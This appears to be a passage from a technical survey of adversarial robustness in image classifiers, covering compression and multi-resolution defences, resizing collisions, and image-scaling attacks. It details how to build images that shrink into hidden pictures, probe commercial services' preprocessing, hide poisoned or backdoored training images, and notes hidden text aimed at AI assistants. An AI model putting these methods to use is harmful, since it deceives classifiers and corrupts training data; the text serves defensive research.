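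*Keep It Real* identifies diffusion-based codecs as the most promising, because they produce the most realistic pictures, but they needed too much compute for its tests. Results for diffusion purifiers are discouraging. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak, an attack that uses low-frequency changes, reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The test used only 64 pictures, and the attack limits how different a picture looks instead of using a fixed ε, so the result isn't directly comparable with the CRDR figures. Still, it shows that a realistic reconstruction can contain an adversarial change. *TARO*'s own purifier was substantially more robust to the same attack.

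Keeping the defence secret is no more promising for learned compression than it was for resizing. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) re-examines a method for protecting codecs that its inventors had tested only against attackers who did not account for it. According to the paper, it is unrealistic to assume that attackers will not account for the defence, because the designs of standard codecs are public.

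### Reading several resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, use downsampling to give the classifier extra views of a picture while keeping the original detail. Their software copies a 32×32 picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, adds random noise, enlarges every copy to full size and adds noise again. It also shifts the copies by up to three pixels and slightly changes their contrast and colour. The classifier receives all four copies as one stack with 12 colour channels instead of three. The design was inspired by the human eye, which makes small movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution.

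Plain downsampling can remove a perturbation entirely, but this stack includes a full-size copy, so every perturbation remains in at least one image. The attacker has to overcome evidence at several scales. A fine checkerboard affects the full-size copy but averages out in the other three, while a broad change in brightness affects all four.

The defence also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack changes the final layer's prediction for a picture of a dog to "car", the earlier layers' predictions are often still "dog". They combine the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and finally ranks the classes by each one's third-highest remaining score.

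Suppose four layers give "dog" 2 points and "car" 0, while a fifth, fooled layer gives "dog" 0 and "car" 20. A plain average favours "car" by 4 to 1.6. CrossMax prevents one very confident layer from deciding the result by using each class's third-highest adjusted score, which is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so "dog" wins.

Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the stacked copies alone gave 41% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 25% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Adding CrossMax raised these figures to 53% and 46%, and combining three such models gave 72% and 48%. Adding light adversarial training as well gave 78% and 51%, compared with 74% and 43% for the best models on the RobustBench ranking at the time. The CIFAR-10 results came from only 128 images, so the two highest scores have a margin of error of seven or eight points, and the lead over RobustBench on that dataset could have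 been due to chance.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking. In one check, they retrained the final layer to guarantee that every picture had an adversarial example nearby, but the original evaluation found one for only 60% of the pictures. They then built a stronger attack in stages, testing each stage on 100 pictures.

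| Attack at ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The change that most improved the attack on CIFAR-10 was replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the perturbation. Under CrossMax, the layer that supplies the deciding score can change with the picture, which makes the gradient unreliable. Perturbations computed on the simpler version still worked on the full defence. Combining this attack with a second one lowered accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%.

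These are corrected figures. The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but its code applied the 8/255 limit incorrectly. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture, so changes could reach 160/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) identified the mistake, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged it and repeated their tests.

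Fort also reported preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under a properly limited attack, still far below the original 48%. This is consistent with the 13.6% because Fort used a stronger model than the public code produces. Zhang and colleagues could not attack the models with the highest claimed scores, which combine three networks or add adversarial training, because those models were not public.

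Fort also questions what should count as a successful attack. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of possible labels. Most people called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, just as the model had. If an 8/255 change can alter what people see in a 32×32 picture, some of the model's "errors" may be reasonable answers. Two pictures with a restricted choice of labels cannot show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked like anything recognisable.

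The original paper also proposed a broader hypothesis, that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes people can interpret. The re-evaluation counts against this, because the model's gradients looked meaningful but it was still easy to fool. Robustness does not guarantee human-like vision either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, no better than guessing, on pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. The majority choice among other participants matched a person's own choice about 86% of the time.

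### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training still provides much more robustness than learned compression or multi-resolution models. The table combines results from *Keep It Real*, Reznik and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The ImageNet rows all use 100-step PGD at 4/255. The CIFAR-10 rows use 8/255, with the custom attack for the multi-resolution model and AutoAttack for the adversarially trained one.

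| System | Dataset | No attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with high-realism CRDR | ImageNet | 62.0% | 20.8% |
| ResNet-101, adversarial training | ImageNet | 71.0% | 46.5% |
| Swin-L, adversarial training | ImageNet | 79.7% | 63.9% |
| Multi-resolution ResNet-152 with CrossMax | CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 10.9% |
| Best adversarially trained model | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Swin-L leads partly because it is a much larger network than ResNet-50, but ResNet-101 belongs to the same family as ResNet-50 and still more than doubles CRDR's robust accuracy. *Keep It Real* compares CRDR with two adversarially trained models from 2019 and 2020, which scored 33% and 28% under a ten-step attack, and CRDR's 36% looks competitive only next to models of that age.

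Compression has the practical advantage of working in front of an existing classifier without retraining. However, CRDR makes classification with ResNet-50 take about four times as long and lowers its accuracy on unattacked ImageNet pictures from about 81% to 62%. By comparison, Bunzel found that adversarially trained ImageNet models score on average 8.5 percentage points below ordinary models with the same architecture.

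Some of the remaining gap to perfect robust accuracy may be impossible to close. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people also misclassified many of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that its best model got wrong. This gives some support to Fort's complaint about the 8/255 limit, but the complaint applies to adversarially trained models too, so it does little to explain why the multi-resolution defence trails them.

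Putting a codec in front of an adversarially trained model can reduce its accuracy. *Keep It Real* tested high-realism CRDR with 11 leading models from RobustBench, and every model became less accurate, both with and without an attack. The most robust of them at 4/255, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, fell from 71% to 67%. The researchers suggest that compression may remove features these models rely on, or that the models may have overfitted to uncompressed images and PGD perturbations.

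## Inputs that differ but become identical after resizing

The defences described so far failed because attackers found changes that survive preprocessing. Preprocessing such as resizing can also cause an error by removing a change that alters the correct answer, because the classifier then never receives the detail it needs.

### Collisions

A collision is a pair of different inputs that become identical after preprocessing. Every lossy step has collisions, because a step without them could be reversed exactly and would lose nothing. They are also very common. A 2×2 block of 8-bit pixels can take 256⁴ forms, but its rounded mean can take only 256 values, so on average about 16.8 million blocks share each one.

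Pictures that look nothing alike can become identical after resizing. Suppose software halves each side of a 4×4 picture by area averaging. The matrix D, which reduces a row of four pixels to two, has the rows (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½). The software applies D along the rows and then down the columns, so each output pixel is the average of a 2×2 block, and any two pictures with the same block averages produce the same output.

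| Picture A | Picture B | Either picture after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 200 100 200 | 100 100 100 100 | 150 150 |
| 100 200 100 200 | 200 200 200 200 | 150 150 |
| 100 200 100 200 | 100 100 100 100 | |
| 100 200 100 200 | 200 200 200 200 | |

In picture A, the horizontal pass turns every row into (150, 150). In picture B, it leaves the rows at 100 and 200, and the vertical pass then averages them to 150. A person can see which way the stripes run in each picture, but the classifier receives the same grey square both times. If the classifier answers "vertical" 90% of the time, it is right about A 90% of the time and about B 10% of the time, an average of 50%. Any other probability gives the same average, so a bigger network or more training can't raise it.

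### What preprocessing can and can't add

The data processing inequality is the general form of this result. Let y be the true class, x the original picture and z the processed picture, which depends only on x and perhaps on random choices unrelated to y. Then

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. In plain words, processing a picture cannot add information about its true class. If pictures A and B are equally likely, the original carries one bit of information about the direction of the stripes and the shrunken picture carries none. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a matching result for accuracy with two classes. The best possible classifier of processed pictures makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier of the originals.

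Real classifiers learn from limited data, however, and preprocessing can help them. Turgeman and Tirer study two classes of points in d dimensions, each a round cloud of noise about its own centre. The classifier estimates the centres from N examples of each class and chooses the nearer one. Its error rate is approximately

Q(√S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²))),

where S measures the separation of the centres relative to the noise and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The preprocessing step reduces d but keeps the direction that separates the centres, so it removes only noise. With S = 2.25 and 100 examples per class, going from 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 lowers the error rate from 26% to 20%. With 5,000 examples per class it lowers it from 7.5% to 7.1%, and with unlimited data the rate is 6.7% either way. Resizing comes with no such guarantee, because it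 discards fine detail whether or not the classes differ there.

Mutual information is an average over the pictures that normally occur. If ordinary photographs with different labels very rarely become identical after resizing, resizing loses almost no information about the label, and test accuracy barely changes. But an attacker who can build such a pair can use it even if it would almost never occur naturally.

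### Networks that ignore what they receive

A network can also be insensitive to detail that survives resizing. Most research on adversarial examples concerns excessive sensitivity, where a change to the input alters the model's answer but not the true class. Excessive invariance means that the model's answer stays the same even when the true class changes.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using a network that can run backwards. The network outputs as many numbers as the picture contains. For ImageNet, 1,000 of them are class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one picture with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second picture but received exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. The network's error rate was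 29.5%, close to VGG19's 28.7%. A gradient-based version of the attack produced similar failures in an ordinary ResNet-152.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes the problem partly to cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which doesn't train a network to use more evidence once it has enough to predict the label. The paper tests this by adding one pixel to each MNIST training digit, in a position that reveals the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training digits but got 74% wrong when the extra pixel was missing. In a second test, each class had its own background texture, and the error rate was 88% when the textures were shuffled.

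Their remedy adds a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trains the main network to make that prediction fail. This pushes information about the class into the scores. In the reversible network, the remedy reduced the error rate from 57% to 35% in the pixel test and from 74% to 60% in the texture test.

### Why resisting small changes can increase the other error

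These attacks can change the input by any amount. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that this makes attacking the final label trivial, because an attacker can replace an 8 with an image of another digit that the model already mistakes for an 8. They therefore looked for changes that alter the true class but stay within the usual perturbation budgets. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

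Suppose a model keeps its correct answer for a picture under every change up to size ε. If a change within that limit gives the picture a different true class, the model must be wrong about the altered picture. If ε is too small to allow such a change, the model avoids this error, but it may still be fooled by larger changes that don't affect the true class. No choice of ε rules out both errors, because pixel distance doesn't measure how different two pictures look to people. In one ImageNet photograph, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

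To test this on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues searched for a training digit of another class that closely resembled the target after a small rotation, shift or similar adjustment. They then made the target as similar to that digit as the budget allowed. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, with pixel values from 0 to 1, 37 of 100 automated attacks succeeded. Attacks that one of the researchers made by hand succeeded 88% of the time.

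The next table shows how often four models' labels matched the new labels people gave to automatically altered digits. ABS is a defence that compares a digit with a learned model of each class, and Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white.

| Budget | Undefended | Adversarial training at ε = 0.3 | ABS | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 18% | 8% |

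Every defended model did worse than the undefended one, although the samples are small and the 16% figure comes from a larger budget than the model was trained with. Another defence was mathematically proven to have at least 87% accuracy on test digits for any change up to 0.4. On all 100 automated examples at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the budget alters the true class.

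Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because unusually few of MNIST's digits lie between two classes, which lets a model succeed with crude cues. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels as an example, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST but would be little help with handwriting in general.

A budget of 0.4 is 102 brightness levels out of 255, far more than the 8 levels common in tests on photographs. The researchers chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models could withstand such large changes. Even so, MNIST models trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to the new attacks than undefended models were. For CIFAR-10, the paper cites evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people.

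Robustness doesn't increase every kind of invariance. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident of a chosen class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. By the same measure, real pictures of a class varied along about 10. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones were confident about a narrower range of inputs, which varied along fewer dimensions. This is compatible with the MNIST results, which concern small edits that change which digit an image shows, rather than the whole set of images that a network accepts.

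### From learned invariance to a fixed resizing step

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example that is the closest link to preprocessing. Suppose a program sets every MNIST pixel below 0.5 to black and the rest to white. Most digits are already nearly black and white, so this removes most ℓ∞ perturbations smaller than 0.5. But if someone adds strokes of brightness 0.49 to a 1 until a person reads it as a 4, thresholding erases the strokes. The comparison of ABS with Binary-ABS is consistent with this, since Binary-ABS, which uses thresholding, agreed with people less often at both budgets.

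Resizing need not involve the same trade-off. For a linear map, the 2019 paper relates sensitivity to the largest singular value, which is the most the map can stretch a change, and invariance to the null space. These can vary independently. When shrinking an image by a factor of k per side, nearest-neighbour resizing and area averaging have null spaces of the same size, but their largest singular values are 1 and 1/k respectively. Even averaging adds no real protection against an informed attacker, so resizing can make a classifier insensitive to some changes without making it harder to attack through others.

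The MNIST experiments are therefore evidence about trained models and thresholding, not about resizing. Learned invariance depends on the network, and better training can reduce it, whereas a collision in the resizing step affects every network after it, however well trained. But resizing removes patterns according to their scale rather than their meaning, so a collision causes an error only when the correct answer depends on the lost detail.

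### Exact collisions in vision-language models

Cakiroglu and colleagues built pairs of pictures that differ at full size but become identical when shrunk, for use with vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In a typical pair, one picture has two visible bands and the other has three, and the model is asked how many there are. The method is based on image-scaling attacks, which instead make a picture show different content after software shrinks it.

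The third band repeats the null-space pattern (1, −3, 3, −1), multiplied by 20, so no pixel changes by more than 60 levels. The pattern must be exact for the resized values to be identical. When the researchers computed 72 null-space patterns with fractional values and rounded them to whole numbers, about 1% of the resized values still differed each time, so they worked with the whole-number weights that the resizing software uses internally.

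They prove that every such downscaler has null-space patterns made entirely of whole numbers if the picture is wide enough. These numbers can be too large to use, because an 8-bit pixel can't change by more than 255. For bicubic resizing at a scale factor of 1.5, any such pattern away from the picture's edges must contain an entry of at least 28 billion. The table gives the largest entry in the patterns they found for Pillow's anti-aliased filters. "None" means they proved their construction impossible. Lanczos is a wider kernel that keeps edges sharp.

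| Filter | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 3.01 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box (area averaging) | not settled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | none | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bicubic | none | 3 | 13 | none | 5 | 2 |
| Lanczos | none | none | none | none | not settled | 16 |

So neither anti-aliasing nor averaging every pixel prevents exact collisions. Changing the filter may make an existing pair resize to different images, but an attacker can often build another pair for the new filter.

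The researchers also checked 20 bicubic configurations based on released models. They could construct collisions for 17, all with whole-number scale factors of 2, 3, 4 or 6, including settings for CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. They ruled out the construction for the other three, which have factors of 1.5 and 2.5. Four of the 20 configurations, including two of those three, use image sizes that the model doesn't use by default, so the results for those four don't apply to the default pipelines.

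To certify a pair, the software computes a cryptographic fingerprint of everything the preprocessor passes to the model, including pixel values, picture dimensions and text tokens. The researchers checked that altering any of these fields changes the fingerprint. If the two pictures' fingerprints match, the model receives identical inputs and its average accuracy on the pair must be 50%. Asking it to reason for longer or look again can't raise that accuracy, although sending an enlarged crop of the original might.

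All 45 pairs built for three models passed, as did all 24 built for four more preprocessors. The 147 controls, which included patterns of the same strength outside the null space, all failed. The model gave both pictures exactly the same decision scores in all 18 pairs for which the researchers measured them.

The method is harder to apply to ordinary photographs. None of 200 benchmark pictures had an original size that gave a whole-number scale factor. After resizing them to 896×896, the researchers could build certified pairs from 48, but the marks were clearly legible in only 8. Many pixels were too close to black or white to hold the pattern. JPEG compression on the way to the model can also break a pair, and the method doesn't work on a model that processes pictures at their original size. However, an attacker who controls the file can choose a suitable size and format.

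In the table, "none" means only that no pattern cancels exactly in every picture it is added to. Two different pictures can still become identical after resizing because the results are rounded. At a scale factor of 1.5, the original has 2.25 times as many pixels as the small picture, so such pairs must exist, but the two originals may look the same to a person.

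## Image-scaling attacks: controlling the small image by changing few pixels

In the collisions described so far, the model can't distinguish two pictures that a person can tell apart. An image-scaling attack also relies on what resizing discards, but it hides a complete second picture. The attacker alters a cover image, such as a photograph of a sheep, so that it still looks like a sheep at full size but shrinks to a picture of a wolf, which the classifier then receives.

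*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed how to build such images automatically. The attack requires the resizing step, because without it the classifier would receive the same pixels the person sees.

### Counting the pixels that matter

When nearest-neighbour resizing shrinks a 2,240×2,240 photograph of a sheep to 224×224, it copies one pixel from each 10×10 block. If an attacker replaces that pixel in every block with the matching pixel of a 224×224 picture of a wolf, the classifier receives exactly the wolf picture. The attacker has changed 50,176 pixels, or 1% of the photograph, and the other 99% still show the sheep.

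If the photograph is downscaled with a fixed-size bilinear kernel, the attacker has to alter 4% of its pixels. This rises to 16% with a fixed-size bicubic kernel and 100% with area averaging.

The formula η/‖r‖₂, from the discussion of informed attackers, gives the smallest ℓ2 change that moves one output pixel by η. Suppose the small sheep and the small wolf differ by 100 brightness levels at a typical pixel. The last column of the table gives the required change as a root-mean-square (RMS) change per pixel over the whole photograph.

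| Method at k = 10 | Pixels altered | ‖r‖₂ | ℓ2 cost for one output pixel | RMS change over the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 50,176 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Bilinear, fixed kernel | 200,704 | 0.50 | 200 | 20 |
| Bicubic, fixed kernel | 802,816 | 0.64 | 156 | 16 |
| Area averaging | 5,017,600 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 |

With nearest-neighbour resizing, the attacker changes one pixel in each block by 100 levels. With averaging, the smallest perturbation that works changes every pixel in the block by 100 levels, so the wolf replaces the sheep in the full-size image too. Bicubic resizing uses more pixels than bilinear but requires a smaller perturbation, because it gives each of the four central pixels a weight of 0.32, compared with 0.25 for bilinear.

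With nearest-neighbour resizing, the RMS change also depends on the size of the photograph. It is 100/k, so doubling the photograph's width and height halves it. With averaging, the RMS change stays at 100 however large the photograph is.

### Computing the altered photograph

Copying pixels is enough for nearest-neighbour resizing. For other kernels, Xiao and colleagues look for the smallest change that produces the hidden picture. If x is the cover image, δ the change and t the target picture that the attacker wants the classifier to receive, the problem is to

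minimise ‖δ‖₂² subject to ‖D(x + δ) − t‖∞ ≤ τ and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 255.

The first condition requires every pixel of the small image to be within τ levels of the target. Xiao and colleagues set τ to 1% of the brightness range, or about 2.5 levels. The second condition keeps every pixel of the photograph within the valid range. The quantity to minimise is a sum of squares and the conditions are linear, so this is a quadratic programming problem, which standard software can solve.

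Solving for five million unknowns at once would be slow, so Xiao and colleagues use the fact that libraries shrink a picture horizontally first and then vertically. The attack works backwards through these steps. In the example, it first takes a version of the sheep that is 224 pixels wide and 2,240 high, and alters each of the 224 columns so that it shrinks to the matching column of the wolf. It then alters each of the 2,240 rows of the full photograph so that it shrinks to the matching row of this intermediate picture. Each column or row is a separate problem with 2,240 unknowns per colour channel. The result is slightly less precise than solving the whole problem at once.

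The attacker also needs the weights in D. Open-source code contains them, but it is quicker to give the library a black picture with a white diagonal and shrink it in one direction. Each column contains a single white pixel, so the brightness of the output shows how much weight that pixel received.

*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) creates attack images without optimisation. For each pixel of the hidden picture, Lohn's program copies the value into the four pixels of the original image that bilinear downscaling combines to produce it. The four weights add to one, so the output pixel has exactly that value whatever the individual weights are.

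### Why the attacker doesn't need to know the classifier

The optimisation problem does not include the classifier. If the small image is almost identical to t, any classifier will almost certainly give it the same label as t. The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the size of the small image, but not the network's weights, training data or even outputs, so the same file works against every model that uses the same resizing step.

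An ordinary adversarial perturbation makes a classifier give the wrong answer for the picture it receives. In an image-scaling attack, the classifier correctly recognises the wolf in the small image it receives. Quiring and colleagues point out that the attack would therefore succeed even against a network that resisted every adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training doesn't prevent the attack, because it teaches a network to keep its answer when the small image changes slightly, and this attack changes the small image completely.

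The usual perturbation budgets are a poor measure of this attack. A single pixel may have to change by 200 levels or more, far beyond an ℓ∞ budget of 8. The ℓ2 size is less unusual. In the nearest-neighbour example, with brightness values between 0 and 1, it is about 152, compared with about 120 for changing every value in the same photograph by 0.031 (8 levels). But the attacker concentrates the change in isolated dots ten pixels apart, which are hard to see without zooming in.

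The attack is also more fragile than most perturbations, because it depends on the exact size of the small image. Lohn hid a shark in a photograph of a sloth so that it appeared at 299×299 pixels. With one pixel more or fewer on each side, fragments of the shark appeared only in the corners, where the old and new sampling positions still line up. Lohn could also add a third picture, a boat, that appeared at 224×224, so a person viewing the file saw a sloth, while one classifier received the shark and another received the boat.

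Cropping, rotating or blurring the photograph before resizing it can also disrupt the attack. According to Xiao and colleagues, an attacker who knows about these steps can often adjust the attack to account for them. Contrast also limits the attack, because black dots from a dark hidden picture are easy to notice on a white cover image.

The hidden picture can contain anything, including text meant for an AI assistant, as Zeeshan (2025), in *Chameleon*, demonstrates.

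### The interplay of downsampling and convolution

Quiring and colleagues traced the vulnerability to the way resizing combines convolution with downsampling. Convolution slides the kernel along a row of pixels and computes a weighted average at each position, so it reads every pixel. Downsampling then keeps only one of these averages for every k pixels. The remaining averages still cover every pixel if the kernel is at least k pixels wide, but a narrower kernel skips some.

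If the kernel is w pixels wide and the picture shrinks by k in both directions, the share of pixels that the software reads is at most

(w/k)².

The share falls with the square of k, so an attacker who can choose the file's size can make the share as small as the upload limit allows.

Skipping pixels causes aliasing, which is usually accidental, as when a striped shirt shimmers on television. Quiring and colleagues describe the attack as targeted aliasing, in which the attacker designs a fine pattern that matches the sampling positions and becomes a chosen picture when the image is downscaled.

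They illustrate both factors by hiding a cat in another photograph. With a kernel one pixel wide, the cat is invisible in the large picture at k = 4, when the software reads 6% of the pixels, but shows through at k = 1.3, when it reads 59%. At k = 4, widening the kernel to two pixels also makes the cat visible, and widening it to four forces the attacker to overwrite the whole photograph.

Some scale factors make the attack easier than the kernel's width suggests. In OpenCV, the centre of each output pixel lands exactly on an original pixel when k is an odd whole number. The bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels all give the neighbouring pixels a weight of zero there, so the software copies a single pixel, as in nearest-neighbour resizing. If an attacker used a 2,016×2,016 cover image (k = 9) instead of a 2,240×2,240 one, bilinear resizing would read 1 pixel in 81 instead of 4 in 100, and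 the RMS change in the example would fall from 20 levels to 11. TensorFlow 1.14 placed the centres differently and copied single pixels at every whole-number factor, including 10.

### How often the attack works and how well it hides

A successful attack has to produce the right small image and keep the hidden picture out of sight at full size. Quiring and colleagues measured the two separately. They took 600 pairs of ImageNet photographs, with 120 pairs in each of five ranges of scale factor between 2 and 10, and hid one photograph of each pair in the other. They fed the small images to a VGG19 network. If the solver found no solution with the tolerance τ at 1 level, they raised it step by step to as much as 50.

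The small image counted as correct if the network's five most likely labels for it included at least one of the five most likely for the hidden photograph. By this measure, the attack worked against nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing in all three libraries tested (OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow). The main exception was Pillow's bilinear filter, where the success rate was 87% because some image pairs had no solution.

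In a test of concealment, 36 people looked at altered photographs and said which of three classes they could see: the cover's, the hidden picture's or an unrelated one. The attack counted as successful only if a person chose the cover's class alone. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most altered photographs passed this test at scale factors above 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic filters, whose kernels widen with the scale factor, people noticed the hidden class every time. Someone who saw odd specks on the cover but didn't recognise the hidden class still counted as deceived, so the test doesn't show whether people found the photographs that passed suspicious.

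Quiring and colleagues also measured how closely the altered photograph matched the original, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio. For 8-bit images this is 20·log₁₀(255/RMS change) decibels, and a higher value means a closer match. They treated values above 25 decibels as a strong match and values below 15 as a failed attack. Attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow exceeded 25 decibels at the larger scale factors. In the sheep-and-wolf example, the ratio is 28 decibels for nearest neighbour, 22 for fixed bilinear and 8 for averaging.

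Lohn tested TensorFlow's default settings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using each once as a 2,000×2,000 cover image and once as a hidden 299×299 image. At this scale factor of 6.7, the attack changed about 9% of the cover's pixels. Lohn targeted Inception V3, which takes 299×299 inputs, and also tested the same files on VGG16, which takes 224×224 inputs.

| Files | Inception V3 gives the cover's label | Inception V3 gives the hidden label | VGG16 gives the cover's label | VGG16 gives the hidden label |
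|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.9% | 0.2% | 71.3% | 0.1% |
| Altered | 0.2% | 86.6% | 34.3% | 0.0% |

Inception V3 recognised the hidden pictures about as often as it recognised ordinary photographs. VGG16 never gave the hidden label, which confirms that the attack depends closely on the size to which the image is scaled. But VGG16 recognised only half as many of the cover images as before, because stray pixels from the hidden pictures reached its input.

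### Tests on commercial image services

Xiao and colleagues first tested programs built with three machine-learning frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. They hid a 224×224 image of a wolf in a 672×224 image of a sheep, and the attack worked against each framework's default resizing method. They then tested image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, whose resizing methods were undisclosed.

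To find the settings, they assumed that each service shrank pictures to a square between 201 and 300 pixels wide, using one of three common methods from OpenCV or Pillow, which left 600 combinations. They made white test images that each hid a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat, with each animal appearing only under one particular combination. If the service answered "zebra", for example, it was probably using the zebra's settings. At four combinations per image, testing them all took 150 queries, or a few minutes. Cakiroglu and colleagues cite 2026 work showing that black-box queries can still recover a system's preprocessing settings.

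| Service | Inferred size | Inferred method |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 227×227 | OpenCV bilinear |
| Baidu | 256×256 | OpenCV bicubic |
| Aliyun | 224×224 | OpenCV bilinear |
| Tencent | 224×224 | OpenCV bilinear |

The main test used 935 photographs from 17 categories, none of which included sheep or similar animals. Each was cropped to 800×600 pixels, and the same sheep was hidden in all of them. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely label every time. Azure returned a list of tags, which included "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60% of the pictures.

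These figures show that the attackers controlled what the services received, but not that the sheep was well hidden. Shrinking an 800×600 picture to 224×224 gives scale factors of 3.6 and 2.7, and most of the altered photographs in the later user study deceived people only at higher factors. At these factors, a fixed bilinear kernel reads about 42% of the pixels, and the bicubic kernel that Baidu appeared to use reads all of them.

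The results also describe the services as they were in 2019. Xiao and colleagues reported the problem to all four companies. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and began working on a fix, and Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing possible solutions.

### Hiding poisoned training images

Training software shrinks pictures too, so an attacker can use the same method to corrupt a model's training data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds altered examples to the training set so that the trained model makes a particular mistake. People who check the data might notice an altered picture or a wrong label, but they have much less to notice if the alteration appears only after resizing.

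*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* tested two forms of poisoning on CIFAR-10. The researchers enlarged the pictures from 32×32 to 256×256 pixels, and TensorFlow shrank them again for training. At this whole-number factor of 8, their version of TensorFlow read only one pixel in 64, the best case for an attacker at that factor.

The first form was a backdoor, in which the attacker adds a black square to the corner of some training pictures and gives them all the same label, so the network learns to associate the square with that label. When the attacker altered 5% of the training pictures, the network gave the chosen label to almost every test picture with a square, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. Hiding the squares by scaling, either in the test pictures alone or in the training pictures as well, did not reduce the success rate.

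The second form leaves every label correct. Suppose the attacker wants the network to call one particular dog a cat. The attacker blends a faint copy of the dog into many cat pictures, using

X′ = 0.3Z + 0.7X,

where X is a cat picture and Z is the dog. The network learns to associate the dog's features with cats and later misclassifies the unaltered photograph of the dog. Without scaling, a ghostly dog is visible in the training pictures. With scaling, it appears only in the small versions, and the success rate falls only slightly.

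Scaling made the faint dog imperceptible, but the black square left unusual noise in its corner that a careful viewer could find. The dog was easier to hide because it required smaller pixel changes. Blending at 30% reduces a typical difference of 100 levels to 30, and changing one pixel in 64 by 30 levels gives an RMS change of only about 4. Turning a bright corner black requires much larger changes in a small area.

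The researchers also tried to detect the altered files by shrinking each one, enlarging it again and comparing the brightness histograms of the two versions. This caught 94.5% of the pictures with a blended dog at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Comparing where in the picture each brightness level occurred caught 48.2%. Neither method reliably found the hidden squares, which cover too little of the picture. The blended pictures also became much harder to detect reliably when the attacker adjusted the hidden picture's histogram in advance.

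The experiments show that scaling can conceal poison, but they used a small network and simple poisoning methods, so they do not establish how much poison a large modern model would need. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues knew of no one who had used the method on a public dataset.

### Which library defaults are still vulnerable

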